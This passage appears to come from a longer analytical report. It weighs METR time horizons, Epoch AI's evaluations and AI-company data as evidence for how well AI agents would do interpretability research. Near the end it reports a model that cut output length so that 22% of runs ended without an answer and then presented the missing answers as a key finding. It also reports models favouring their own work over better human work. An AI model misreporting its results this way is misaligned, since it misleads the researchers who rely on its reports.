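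### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. With t for the human time, the curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

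where p is the probability that the model succeeds and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. Suppose h is 27 hours and β is 1. The model would then succeed on 90% of three-hour tasks, and its success rate would fall to 80% at 6.75 hours.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, up from about one hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, so this is good evidence that agents will make fewer of the programming errors that held back GPT-5.4 on the circuits, and that they can manage longer sequences of experiments.

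We cannot conclude that a model can do 27 hours of interpretability research, because the errors that have caused trouble in interpretability are often ones that a person could spot in seconds. To reject its Portuguese feature, Opus 5 only had to compare two numbers, which is a very short task by METR's measure. It could surely have made the comparison if asked, but it lacked the judgement to reject the feature on that basis.

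Even for software, the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. The same check would be sensible before applying time horizons to interpretability.

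The pace of improvement may not carry over to interpretability either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics. A computer can easily check answers in these areas, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model practises and receives a reward for each success. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Some interpretability tasks, such as predicting a feature's activations on new texts, can provide an automatic reward, but nobody has an equally reliable reward for explaining a circuit in words.

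METR's newer tasks are more relevant because some of them call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff scored them and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

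Designing an evaluation is much like designing an interpretability experiment. A good evaluation gives different results for a model that has an ability and one that only appears to have it, and a good experiment gives different results for competing explanations of a component. The failure on METR's task is therefore a stronger reason for caution about interpretability agents than a long time horizon is for optimism.

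That weakness may not last, since Newsroom America also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that none of the designs were useful, unless METR's bar is lower than what its staff would use in practice. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

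### Work inside AI companies

AI companies' own research also gives reason for caution. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to check.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to estimate the size of the difference. Other forecasters had extrapolated time horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Naam compared these with the horizons implied by internal data from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

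These ratios are one commentator's calculation, and the two sides of the comparison may define success differently. A METR task comes with complete instructions and often an automatic check, but an employee may reject working code because it doesn't fit the rest of the project. Dividing a model's time horizon by 33 would not show how well it would do on interpretability. The calculation mainly illustrates the risk of using an index to predict a time horizon, then using the time horizon to predict performance on real research. Predicting interpretability performance from the same index would require a further step, and the main evidence for that step is the comparison of four models.

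### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work its staff do, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Its researchers grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to give the task to the model.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met this standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This 17-point gap on practical work is a more direct reason than any of the correlations to doubt that a general index can be used to choose between leading models.

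The result doesn't mean Fable 5.2 would also be better at interpretability. Most of Epoch's tasks don't involve the inside of a network, and a model could lose points for an ugly chart. But two of the faults Hong describes would matter in interpretability. The models relied heavily on their first attempts, much as MAIA did when it settled on a description after a single underwater picture. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for any system that uses the same model to do the research and to judge it.

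In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% each. They generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions, but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

One task was to run a pilot experiment on other language models. Astra set the limit on the length of their output so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

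The code had run and the numbers were real, so a benchmark that checks only for working code would have passed it. An interpretability agent could easily make the same mistake. If it patched the wrong position in the text, the target model's output might not change, and the agent could report that the component plays no part in the task. To catch this, the agent would have to try the patch on a component known to matter before accepting a negative result.
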